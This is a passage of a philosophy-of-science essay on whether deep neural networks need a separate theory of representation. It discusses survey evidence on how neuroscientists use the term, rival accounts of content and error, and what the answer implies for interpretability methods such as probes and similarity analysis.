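The choice of description mattered far more, explaining about a fifth of the variation. Scientists were willing to say that the area responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them. Their average answer on whether it represented them was "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around that midpoint. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority in all three disciplines said yes.

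The fourth account described a brain area that normally responds to faces but once responded to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to call this a misrepresentation. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to do so, and philosophers were somewhat less unwilling.

Favela and Machery conclude in the published article that the concept may be imprecise. Their earlier draft, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), was harsher. It called the uses of the concept "unclear and confused" and argued that scientists should reform or eliminate it. In later discussions, they gave those two words specific meanings. A concept is unclear if applying it commits people to very little, for example about the scale or function of the brain activity. It is confused if it conflates two different things. Smoke is a sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas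 a map can misrepresent a city. Favela and Machery think that scientists who won't speak of misrepresentation are treating representations as if they were signs like smoke.

The evidence that the concept is unclear is fairly good, though weaker for some conditions than for others. For instance, neuroscientists were slightly more likely to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces. If this made no real difference to them, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, so the result leaves open whether it affects their judgment.

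The evidence of confusion is weaker. Someone who is unsure whether the area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresents a house. The choice among the six descriptions explained only 2% of the variation in the answers about the house, so participants seem to have been reluctant to attribute an error to the brain in any terms. A reader made a similar point to Favela and Machery in the comments on their *Precis* of the study, suggesting that scientists might want to know much more about what an area does before saying that it had made a mistake. They accepted that their data could not exclude this, and replied only that the area is well known for processing faces, so it does not seem that it should respond to a house.

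### Objections and replies

In the third account, the wider network gave the activity a function only in the sense of a causal role. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, points out that a causal role differs from a function that explains why something exists. He wants more discussion of how evolution, development and learning help determine what brain activity is about. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, doubt that a sentence about evolutionary pressures would have changed the answers, but agree that only an experiment could show whether it would. The objection matters because most existing theories rely on functions that come from selection or learning, and the survey never asked about those.

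In *Representation Crisis*, Hipólito (2024) takes the scientists' hesitation as support for embodied cognitive science, which holds that brain processes alone cannot explain cognition and that mental representation is a skill people acquire from their culture. But a neutral answer about one brain area fits many views, including that the vignette gave too little information. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, add that an imprecise concept may be useful because people in several disciplines can share it. Their findings would then favour an alternative approach only if that sharing had achieved little.

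Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, accepts that scientists do not use the concept to sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else, but denies that this makes it useless. Researchers who study misinformation sometimes treat it as a virus, because models of how diseases spread also help to describe how false stories spread. A survey that asked them whether a given story was a virus would not measure how useful the comparison is. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops the argument and suggests a different kind of experiment, in which researchers approach the same problem with different concepts and the experimenter measures how well they do. In a similar experiment in 2010, Tania Lombrozo described a simple system to some laypeople by its functions and to others by its mechanism. The two groups then reasoned differently about what caused what.

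The comparison with viruses has a limit, however. Virologists have a precise concept of a virus, so people who borrow it can check how far the likeness goes. If neuroscientists borrow "representation" from maps and pictures, they too should be able to say which features carry over, and one of the most important features of a map is that it can be wrong.

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think that nobody can yet make the concept precise. Neuroscientists want it to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as memory and perception, but they don't know whether the explanation will involve single neurons, whole networks or processes that unfold over time. One of the paper's examples is that pressing on your closed eye makes you see spots of light, because retinal cells respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that the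 cells represent light, because only their response to light has a recognised role in vision. This resembles how function-based theories treat the frog and the bee, and it suggests that scientists may draw finer distinctions in practice than in their survey answers.

In a follow-up article, Favela and Machery gave more weight to the idea that imprecision can be useful, as it may have been for the concept of a gene. They discussed the term with three critics on a podcast, which Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* Favela still leaned towards dropping the word. Machery had come to doubt that philosophers can reform scientific concepts, since scientists tend to ignore or alter their proposals. The neuroscientist John Krakauer argued that the word is used for two unrelated things, the rich mental capacities that people lose in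 Alzheimer's disease and information in neurons that correlates with something outside. The philosopher Rosa Cao was content for neuroscientists to keep using the word for this information, as long as nobody pretends that the information explains those mental capacities.

The same shift in meaning can occur in research on neural networks. A researcher who finds that a pattern in an LLM correlates with plural subjects may call it a representation in the weak sense, then treat it as an explanation of the model's grammar. The survey can't show how often this happens, because AI researchers were not one of the groups it analysed. Favela and Machery acknowledge this gap and had hoped for a broader sample.

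### Information, usability and use

In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, Francis Fallon, Tomás Ryan and colleagues called for a catalogue of the senses of "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) have since sorted the senses into three levels in *Use and usability*. Baker and Lange's group includes Richmond and Cao as well as neuroscientists and computer scientists.

- **Information (Level 1).** A state represents whatever it depends on statistically.
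- **Usability (Level 2).** The information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that later processing could read, or both.
- **Use (Level 3).** The state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

Baker and colleagues do not rank these, because each suits different research. They use vision to illustrate the difference between information and usability. When you look at a cup, the activity of your retina carries information about what the object is, and the rest of the visual system has to work from that. But the information is spread across cells in a way that changes whenever the cup moves or turns, so a simple weighted sum of the cells' activity could not tell cups from other objects. A weighted sum of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, often can.

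If representing the cup only requires carrying information about it, the retina represents the cup. Later areas cannot represent it any better, because processing a signal can lose information about its source but never add any. This makes it hard to say what the later areas are for. If the information must also be usable, the later areas have a clear function, which is to put it into a format that other areas can use. By this criterion, the inferior temporal cortex represents the cup and the retina does not.

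The same thing happens between the layers of a network. Part of the small network that compares pairs of objects is an exact example. Suppose the objects x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, all four pairs are equally likely, and the hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| Pair | Input | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Same | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Same | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Different | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
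| Different | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The input and hidden layers each carry 1 bit of information about whether the objects are the same. Comparing a weighted sum of the two inputs with a threshold gets at most three of the four pairs right, whatever the weights and threshold. In the hidden layer, adding the two units and checking whether the total exceeds 0.5 gets all four right. The hidden layer therefore represents sameness in a more usable way, even though its total information has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5 because it no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1).

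In an image classifier, the pixels correspond to the retina. The output layer usually computes weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so a network that classifies objects well must have put their categories into a form that such sums can extract. Baker and colleagues also describe a network trained only to categorise objects, in which a linear probe could recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or the output. The pose information in those layers was usable, even though it wasn't useful for categorising objects. A developer might still want it, for example to retrain the network to guide a robot's hand.

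Only an intervention can directly test whether the network also uses the pose. Most methods for studying networks belong to one of these levels. Linear probes and representational similarity analysis test usability, while erasing or overwriting an activation tests use. In stitching, researchers feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use what the first one computed.

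Tests of use also have drawbacks. They miss states that do nothing yet but will matter later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone memorised by sound before learning the language. They may also show that a state has an effect without showing what it represents. In the frog, for example, the state's effect on snapping is well established, but its content is still disputed.

### Which of these notions allows for error?

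Misrepresentation does not exist at the level of information. Baker and colleagues imagine somebody wearing glasses that flip the image left to right. The states of this person's visual system carry as much information about a cup's position as anyone else's, even though the person at first reaches to the wrong side of the cup and we would naturally say that their visual system has it in the wrong place. The state that gave the wrong answer about the plural 90% of the time is a similar case.

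Usability allows for error once we specify a goal. Many people see a face in an electrical socket. If sockets and faces produced the same activity in the fusiform face area, that activity would carry information about "face or socket" and would be correct about both. But if the area's task is to help us recognise other people, its response to a socket is a mistake. At the level of use, we can trace a particular failure to its source. When a hand closes on empty air, the misrepresentation is the state that made the hand move as though something were there. Baker and colleagues add that a system may misuse a good state. With the flipping glasses, the brain still has the information about the cup but turns it into the wrong movement.

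When the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", Baker and colleagues leave the researcher to decide whether the state's function was to track the subject or the nearest noun. They acknowledge that usability cannot settle disputes about a system's tasks, and that conclusions about content at the level of use also depend on hypotheses about the system's goals.

None of the three levels, then, provides the standard of error that theories such as Shea's derive from a history of selection or learning. Neuroscientists and people who study networks could work at any of the levels without accepting such a theory. Each level also applies to both brains and networks, so the differences between levels do not create separate notions of representation for organisms and machines.

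Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 computational neuroscience conference, asking which level they thought at and which they published at. The answers varied widely. Some people thought in terms of use but published only on usability, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and its sample self-selected, but it suggests that scientists may use "representation" more loosely in print than in their own thinking, partly because evidence of correlation is much easier to get than evidence of use, particularly in brains.

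### Whole models as representations

People also call an entire trained network a representation, in the way that an economist's equations represent a market. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes this relational sense from the functional sense that applies to states inside a brain or network. In the relational sense, a model represents its target by corresponding to it in some respects, and scientists use the model to learn about the target.

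Such models vary in how much of their detail corresponds to anything. In a simple statistical model that predicts weight from height, almost every term stands for something measurable. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with particles that hop around a grid in discrete steps. The grid and the steps correspond to nothing in a real liquid, yet the model reproduces the overall pattern of flow. Duede thinks that deep networks are more like the grid model. Their inputs and outputs stand for features of the target, but we have no general reason to believe that their hidden units and weights do.

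That judgement rested on evidence from early 2023, before many of the experiments that found and altered particular features. In any case, a network can represent something in one sense without representing it in the other. A network that forecasts rain might represent the weather for the meteorologists who use it even if none of its internal states represented a cloud, and a network that nobody used to study the weather might still have an internal state that represented one. An account of how whole networks represent their subject matter therefore cannot replace a theory of their internal states.

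### What a survey can settle

Favela began the survey project partly because he kept hearing that everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by representation, and the results are strong evidence against that claim. They also make it harder to argue that a theory of networks would depart from cognitive science merely because it didn't allow for misrepresentation. Such a theory would depart from Shea's view, but the neuroscientists in the survey were reluctant to speak of misrepresentation in brains.

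How scientists use the word "representation" cannot show which theory of it is right. The podcast guests compared representation with temperature, a concept that scientists took a very long time to make precise, largely by working with it. A survey of early thermometer users would have shown what they called temperature and where they disagreed, but not what temperature is. Similarly, even if most neuroscientists call any correlation a representation, correlation may not be enough to explain behaviour.

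Scientists' practice could count for or against a theory in one way. Shea wants to account for the explanations that cognitive science gives, so it would be a problem for him if those explanations never relied on a state's being right or wrong. Testing this would require examining the explanations themselves or running the kind of experiment that *Experimental philosophy of science* recommends. Two groups of researchers might receive the same recordings from a network, with one group told what certain states represent and the other told only what they respond to. If the first group were better at predicting the network's mistakes on new inputs, that would be evidence that the notion of error contributes to explanations of the network's behavior, regardless of how the researchers define it.

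## Would a separate theory leave cognitive science?

Coelho Mollo's doubt about a separate theory takes the form of a dilemma. Such a theory has to explain content somehow, and in the ESPP talk he sees a risk either way. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of representation for DNNs explains content either by information and selection or in some other way.
2. If it uses information and selection, it is really an adjusted version of the existing theories.
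3. If it explains content in some other way, the explanations it supports may fall outside the explanatory practice of cognitive science.
4. The case for using cognitive methods on DNNs depends on explaining DNNs in the way that cognitive science explains organisms.
5. Therefore a theory for DNNs either is not separate or weakens the case for using cognitive methods on them.

The fourth premise is only implicit in the talk. Coelho Mollo says that interpretability researchers took over assumptions along with the methods, and that these assumptions come from, and are justified by, the aims of cognitive science. He warns of risks, so his argument is not a proof.

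### How much change makes a new theory?

The second premise depends on more than how we use the word "separate". Philosophers will disagree about whether changing one condition of a theory produces a new version or a new theory, but a single theory can include a lot of variety. In Shea's theory, task functions can come from evolution, learning, a designer's intention or, in organisms, a contribution to survival, yet nobody counts this as several theories. Adding gradient descent as another source would not make it several either.

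These sources belong together because each supplies a standard of success and failure. A change is more than verbal if, and only if, it alters which states count as wrong. For example, a model that always follows the nearest noun will continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Its internal state is wrong on a theory based on training but not on one based on the simplest predictive algorithm, so the two theories differ on what would need repair.

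By this test, letting training take the place of natural selection is an adjustment, and so is accepting indirect links to the world. Coelho Mollo draws the line differently in one respect. He would count it as a fundamental difference if networks represented only how certain groups of people represent the world. But people have states like this too. A child who knows that her brother thinks the biscuits are in the tin represents his representation, and psychologists explain what she does next in the usual way, by what she represents and whether it is correct. A network with only such states would have unusual contents, but an ordinary theory of representation would still assign them.

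The first horn of the dilemma therefore poses little difficulty. If a separate theory turns out to be an adjusted version of the existing one, the case for cognitive methods doesn't change, and only those who wanted a separate theory for its own sake will be disappointed.

### What representational explanation has to achieve

The second horn depends on what cognitive scientists gain by explaining behaviour in terms of representation. One gain is that a single explanation can cover success in varied conditions. Suppose six different patterns of stimulation can tell an animal that there is food on its left, and three different movements will get it there. A list of causal routes from stimulation to movement could have 18 entries. It is shorter and more informative to say that each pattern produces a state that represents food on the left, and that this state leads to whichever movement reaches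 the food.

The other gain is an account of error, in which misrepresentation explains failure just as correct representation explains success. In a reply to critics of his book, Shea adds that success need not be morally good, since an accurate representation can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. He also accepts that much of cognitive science has other aims. Some studies of brain lesions, for example, explain behaviour by the properties of vehicles rather than their contents.

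A theory without information and selection might achieve the same by relying on structural correspondence. A map, for example, can be used for many different journeys, and it can be wrong about a street. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes theories of this kind as an alternative to information-based ones. But philosophers have applied them to brains as well as networks, so somebody who borrowed one for DNNs would not have a separate theory. The second premise is therefore too narrow, because a theory is not separate if it relies on anything that cognitive science already uses to explain content.

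Unlike organisms, DNNs have a training objective that is an explicit formula, and a theory of representation could be based on it. Suppose that, under this theory, a state represents whatever it would have to track for the network to score best on the objective. Suppose also that there are 100 training sentences, and that in 90 of them the subject and the nearest noun have the same grammatical number. A state that tracked the subject's number would allow the network to choose the right verb in all 100 sentences, while one that tracked the nearest noun's number would allow it in only 90. Under this theory, the state represents the subject's number even in a model that actually follows the nearest noun, where it misrepresents that number in ten sentences.

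This theory allows for error without any appeal to how the weights came about. But the developers chose the objective, and Shea's definition already lets a designer's intention set the task, so this theory is also close to an existing one. A new theory is hard to keep separate because any theory that allows for error needs a source for its standard of correctness, and philosophers of cognitive science have already built theories on most of the likely sources.

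Another weakness of the third premise is that cognitive science may not have just one theory of content. In the same reply, Shea sets aside conscious, deliberate thought, allows that it may need a different account, and says he is unsure whether his own extends to it. *Naturalising Representational Content* also argues for pluralism about what makes something a representation with content. If place cells and deliberate thoughts have content for different reasons, and both belong to cognitive science, a theory for DNNs does not fall outside the field merely because it is different. It would fall outside if it did not use the distinction between getting something right and getting it wrong, or if it could not bring varied conditions under one description.

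### From a different theory to different methods

The fourth premise links the theory to the methods, and a related link has already failed in the study of the mind. The thesis of multiple realizability holds that the same mental state could occur in very different physical systems, such as brains and computers. Many philosophers inferred that psychologists could ignore the brain. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject this inference with the example of chess, which people can play with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand. We learn nothing from the material if we already know the rules. But if we had to work out the rules by watching, it would help to notice that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, because that suggests they move in the same way.

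So a method's usefulness depends on whether it helps researchers work out what the parts of a system do. They can damage part of a brain or a network and learn what the system can no longer do, without first settling what gives its states their content. This does not entirely refute the fourth premise, because McGrath and Russin discuss mental states of one kind in different physical systems, whereas defenders of a separate theory might say that brains and networks have different kinds of states. In that case, researchers could keep the methods but could not assume that a result means the same thing in both systems.

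### One account for brains and networks

Shea would say that the dilemma does not arise, since one account covers both brains and DNNs. Natural selection and learning favour systems that reliably reach certain outcomes, and Shea argues that one good way to do so is to compute with internal states that correlate or correspond with features of the problem. So we should expect to find representations wherever selection or learning operates.

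The neuroscientist John Krakauer finds this too liberal. He thinks a system has representations only if it can use some kind of model independently of its current input, as people do when they plan a route at home. Shea replies that Krakauer has confused how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit but not the path of a cannonball, yet the structures the theory describes exist around the cannonball too.

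This reply keeps DNNs within cognitive science, but it allows a state to have content even where that content explains very little. Researchers could therefore show that a network meets Shea's conditions without showing that they gain anything by describing it in terms of content.

Reliable success also does not guarantee that a system meets the conditions. A frog with its brain destroyed can still wipe an irritant off many parts of its body, using a different limb if necessary. Shea thinks this may be a robust outcome without representation, if the frog simply has a collection of direct connections from skin to muscle. An LLM's grammar could, in principle, depend on a similar collection of shortcuts. When an LLM writes out reasons before it answers, the process resembles, at least on the surface, the deliberate thought that Shea sets aside. One theory may therefore cover both brains and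 DNNs and still leave out part of what each does.

### What researchers can find again and change

Rosa Cao also gives a single answer for brains and networks, but hers is pragmatic. On her view, something is a representation if researchers can identify it, re-identify it, and manipulate it effectively to do what representations should do in that context. Identification requires a probe, broadly defined, that picks out a state with causal effects, and the state is a candidate only relative to that probe. Effective manipulation requires that interventions on the state have effects consistent with its supposed role, which excludes arbitrary collections of units assembled to fit the data.

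The pattern for the plural does well by this standard. Researchers can find it again in new sentences, and when they change it, the verb changes. They don't first have to decide whether training is a kind of selection or whether text gives a model enough contact with the world. If Cao is right, the third premise is false, because her account describes what neuroscientists do without requiring selection. But her account is not a separate theory, because it applies to mice as much as to LLMs.

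The difficulty is that "what representations ought to do" depends on what they represent. If a model follows the nearest noun, its internal state behaves as a representation of the nearest noun should. In the many sentences where the nearest noun is also the subject, the state also behaves as a representation of the subject should. Cao accepts a kind of pluralism, in which the answer depends on the setting and the question. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, likewise reads her as making a state's status depend on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it. But then whether "The key to the cabinets are" involves a misrepresentation depends on who is asking.

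A state can also be easy to find again because it is useful to somebody else. Baker, Cao and colleagues mention electrical recordings of brain activity that a security system uses as a person's signature. The recorded pattern stands for the person's identity in the security system, but not in the brain. An account based on what researchers can do with a state has to distinguish these roles, so it needs some fact about which system uses the state.

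Finding a state again may be harder than it sounds. Scientists usually check that something is real by detecting it with several methods and in several contexts. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, argues that these checks fail for the vehicles of memory, and takes this as a reason to be pragmatic about vehicles. This failure also makes Cao's first condition less reassuring. If each method finds a different candidate, every candidate can be a representation relative to some probe, but two laboratories that both claim to study the representation of the plural may be studying different things.

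### Explaining without a definition

Richmond rejects an assumption behind the dilemma. He says philosophers usually begin by noticing that neuroscientists explain things in terms of representations. They then assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and conclude that somebody has to say what the property is. He thinks the explanations work instead because the notion of representation helps scientists build and understand models of a system's causal structure.

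Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably treat some electrical states as 1s and others as 0s, guess that the machine adds numbers, and look for parts that carry out the steps of addition. Scholars have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships, in a similar way. They model a pin and slot inside it in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion, and their debates about which mathematical function fits the part are also debates about what the part represents. This work does not depend on whether the part represents the moon in a philosopher's sense.

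In Richmond's view, neuroscientists also borrow structures from the environment to model the brain. A researcher applying this strategy to an LLM would start from English grammar, in which the number of the subject determines the form of the verb, and look for internal states related in the same way. Richmond expects the strategy to be useful when the ability to be explained concerns something outside the system, the system is complex, and it evolved or was designed to deal with that outside domain. Evolution and design make success more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, Watt's governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, was designed, but we understand it well without asking what its parts represent.

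If this is right, no theory of content could take DNNs out of cognitive science, because cognitive science never depended on such a theory. Richmond draws an analogy with an ecologist who explains a change in fish populations by a decline in trees. The explanation can be true even though biologists tend to agree that no single thing makes something a fish or a tree.

Richmond treats error similarly. A brain area that responds to faces will occasionally respond to an electrical socket. When scientists call this a misrepresentation, they mark it as a departure from the causal structure they mainly want to model. They may ignore it, as mineralogists ignore imperfect crystals, or study it because it reveals something about how the area works.

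Whether an LLM that follows the nearest noun has made an error therefore depends on what researchers want to explain. If they want to explain why it usually gets the verb right, they can treat "The key to the cabinets are" as a departure. Researchers interested in its mistakes will model it with the nearest-noun rule, and the same output will no longer count as a departure. Richmond would choose between the two models by ordinary scientific standards, such as how well each fits with other models and how much it has to leave out. These are good standards for choosing a model, but they allow the answer to "Was the internal state wrong?" to change while the network stays the same. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the network failed by a standard of its own.

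A realist will also want to know why grammar models the network so well. Part of Richmond's answer is that selection and design often make a system's structure reflect that of its environment. Training might do the same, so selection still gives a reason to expect the strategy to work, though it isn't part of what representation is.

### Content as a gloss

Egan agrees that cognitive science can proceed without a theory of representation, but she also argues, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, that no special relation connects a mental state with what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had different content or none, and that scientists always attribute content for practical purposes. A computational theory of early vision, for instance, describes a mechanism that takes in light intensities and outputs the rate at which they change across the image.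 The theory also includes facts about the organism's normal surroundings, such as the correlation between certain internal states and the boundaries of objects. The description of the mechanism and these facts together explain how the mechanism helps an animal to see. When scientists add that a state represents an edge, they supply what Egan calls a gloss, which connects the mechanism with the ability they set out to explain and lets them classify its operations as accurate or mistaken.

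On this view, theories of content were never in the theoretical part of cognitive science, so a separate one could not leave it. A computational theory of an LLM would describe the function it computes, the vehicles and algorithms it uses, and the regularities of its texts. Saying that a state "represents a plural subject" would be a gloss on that theory, as saying that a state "represents an edge" is a gloss on a computational theory of vision.

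Egan even denies that one needs content to bring varied conditions under a single description. In the example with six patterns of stimulation and three movements, she says it is enough that food on the left correlates with a certain internal state, which leads to movements that reach the food. Shea answers that this concedes everything except the word "representation". Egan insists that the dispute is not about a word, because the correlations and the processing explain success, and occasional failure, without content. Which of them is right matters less for the dilemma, because both accept that correlations, internal processing and a history of stabilisation help to explain behaviour. A theory that found the same things in DNNs would therefore support the same sort of explanation on either view.

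Egan's critics doubt that content can stay outside the theory. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends the explanatory role of content against her, using the example of a neural state that goes with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, scientists choose "face" because readers find it the most intuitive. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) replies that a state may represent something even if we can't say exactly what, and that some attributions are better than others. The same sort of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on the system it works in and what it measures there, not on our interests.

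Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists need content to find the vehicles. Experimenters look for neural signals that correlate with some variable, such as the appearance of a cue, provisionally treat the signal as representing it, and then revise both. They may start with how often single cells fire and end up with the timing of activity across a whole population. Similarly, researchers who probe DNNs can see every unit in a network, but to find a direction for the plural, they usually train a classifier on examples already labelled "singular" and "plural". Egan could say that the labels may help researchers find the direction without being part of what they find. She similarly told a reader of her summary that scientists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of meaning, but that their explanation need not use those terms.

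Mace and Roskies also suspect that Egan's position is unstable and will turn into either realism or a pragmatism like Cao's, which covers vehicles as well as content. Richmond reports a similar charge, that views like Egan's end up either denying that there are representations or offering one more theory of what they are. He thinks he escapes the charge because he offers no account of what representation is. The charge is much like the problem Coelho Mollo sees for separate theories.

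### Why the attempt may be worth making

None of this is a reason for philosophers not to try. Coelho Mollo describes DNNs as perhaps a "new kind of beast" that shares some core features with biological cognitive systems and lacks others. Like animals, DNNs learn, deal with new inputs, and have internal states that affect what they do. But many have no body, no contact with the world except through what people have made, and no need to keep themselves alive. Philosophers developed theories for organisms by considering systems that had all of these features, so it is hard to tell which features content requires.

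Anyone writing a theory of representation for DNNs has to decide whether to include each feature. If the theory can account for errors without requiring direct contact with the world, that is a reason to think such contact was never essential, even in animals. If every attempt to leave out function also loses the distinction between correct and incorrect representation, that is evidence that any theory of content needs function. McGrath and Russin make a similar case for networks as models of the mind. Psychologists rarely specify a notion such as compositionality, the way complex thoughts are built from simpler ones, precisely enough to settle in advance how a system must realise it. A network that realises it in an unexpected way may then help them improve the notion.

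Coelho Mollo admits that it is unclear what such a theory could be based on. He argues that nobody can judge a theory that does not exist yet. The bare claim that DNNs are different cannot be tested, but a proposal could be if it named its vehicles, gave a rule for their contents and predicted which corrections would repair which mistakes. It is also risky to settle too early on one definition for every system. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa quote a biologist's warning that a premature definition can end up "suggesting precision where there is none".

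### The cost of two standards

But a separate theory would remove a common standard. Today a researcher can say that a brain area and a layer of a network both represent faces, and critics can ask for the same evidence in both cases. If "represents" followed one theory for brains and another for DNNs, that sentence would make two different claims with one verb. In a podcast transcript published by The Transmitter (2025), Machery replied to Cao's worry about equivocation that neuroscientists do keep their different senses of the word apart. They may do so within their own field, but a word whose meaning changes between fields is harder to track, especially for people who read results from both.

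A standard made for DNNs might also be too easy to meet, since the people who wrote it could choose conditions that networks were already known to satisfy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* accepts that machine-learning researchers may move from their loose use of the word "representation" to the philosophical one, but says that they then have to explain what the representation relation consists in and what determines a representation's content. A theory with no application outside DNNs could meet that demand by stipulating the answers. Existing theories are harder to tailor to networks, because they also have to give sensible results for frogs, bees and people.

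A separate theory would also make it harder to use findings about networks as evidence about people. McGrath and Russin think that if an LLM handles grammar by building sentence structure, linguists might learn from it which operations people use and whether people could acquire them from experience alone. That inference is fairly direct if the LLM and the speaker represent sentence structure in the same sense. With two theories, researchers would first have to show that the LLM's states and the speaker's are alike in whatever way the conclusion requires, for example that they lead to the same mistakes in the same sentences and that correcting them has the same effect.

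## What a separate theory would change for interpretability methods

In his ESPP abstract, Coelho Mollo lists four methods that interpretability researchers took from cognitive science: behavioural tests, ablation (removing a component to see what fails), the study of what makes a unit respond, and functional modelling. Probing, similarity analysis and the attribution of beliefs have much the same origin. If philosophers decided that DNNs need a separate theory of representation, these methods would still produce the same numbers, but researchers might have to draw different conclusions from them. The change would generally have little effect on conclusions about causes and a large effect on conclusions about what a state is about, though there are exceptions on both sides.

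### Why researchers borrow methods

Cognitive scientists have spent decades on a similar problem. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that LLMs, like minds, are hard to understand even for the people who study them most closely. The paper sorts the available methods by Marr's levels of problem, procedure and hardware. For bird flight, these levels correspond to aerodynamics, patterns of flapping, and muscles and feathers. For an LLM, researchers can ask what its training objective rewards, infer its procedures from its errors, and record or alter its activations. *Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) also draws on Marr, and recommends studying individual cases intensively, as neuroscientists do.

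*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* makes a similar case for philosophers. After Levinstein and Herrmann criticised the early truth probes, for instance, other researchers built new sets of statements and used interventions to check whether the model relied on what the probes had found. The paper also argues that interpretability researchers undervalue behavioural studies, which can show where a model fails and so suggest what kind of mechanism to look for.

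Researchers can use cognitive neuroscience as a template for their methods without assuming that LLMs and brains share mechanisms. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) does this, and its analyses of LLMs still suggested strategies that improved models of human decision-making. Borrowing psychological constructs is riskier. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), layers, attention heads and activation patterns do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory.

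### Behavioural tests

Some surprising errors can be predicted from the training objective alone. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string of words, even in tasks where this shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues describe tests that confirmed this in GPT-4, a model from 2023. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This prediction doesn't depend on any claim about the model's internal states, so no theory of representation could undermine it.

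Other behavioural tests are also meant to reveal representations. People who try to remember several coloured shapes at once may see a red square and a blue circle but recall a red circle. Models that process both images and text make similar errors, and make them more often when the objects share more features. Ku and colleagues infer that these models, like people, build their representations of objects from reusable parts, such as colours and shapes, and process several objects in parallel. If a separate theory denied that the models represent colours, researchers could no longer describe the errors as mix-ups between representations, but they could still predict which pictures would produce them.

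Yetman's objection that different procedures can produce the same behaviour also applies to this inference. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on LLMs and linguistics, discusses the objection as it applies to comparisons between models and people.

### Response profiles and probes

Researchers who list the inputs that activate a unit face the problem of the frog and the bee. If a state in an image network is active for horses and sometimes for a cow at night, the list cannot show whether the state represents both animals or misrepresents the cow as a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue that discusses this example, suggests looking at what training optimised the state to do. One commenter rejects this appeal to training history and would call the state mistaken only if it led to bad predictions, such as a confident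 expectation of seeing a horse when somebody turns on a light.

The first suggestion belongs to an adjusted theory. The second could be the start of a separate one, though it would apply to people as well. Supporters of the two suggestions can disagree about whether the state needs repair, but both sides accept the list of images.

Probes raise the same difficulty. According to Joshi and colleagues, a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Automatic descriptions of what a feature stands for are even weaker evidence of representation, because they can score well even when the underlying structure is random.

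### When the strongest signal is the wrong one

Similarity analysis can mislead under any theory of content, because two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden activations. For example, network A, the small network discussed earlier, compares two objects, x₁ and x₂, by adding its two hidden units, and outputs 0 if the objects are the same. Network B does the same task with the hidden units x₁ + x₂ and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), subtracting twice the second from the first.

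| Pair | Input | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Same | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Different | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Different | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both networks are always right, but A gives the two "same" pairs a single pattern and the two "different" pairs separate patterns, while B does the opposite. The distances between patterns in A and the corresponding distances in B have a correlation of about −0.89.

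Something similar happens in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that it cannot. The network computed both correctly for new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one only about 5%, although the network computed both outputs from that layer in the same way. In similarity analysis, this network looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy feature and very different from those that had learned only the hard one, which did not even look much like one another.

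Lampinen and colleagues find two main causes of the gap. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variation. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other cause, shown in the table, is that there are often several ways to compute a hard feature, and they produce different patterns.

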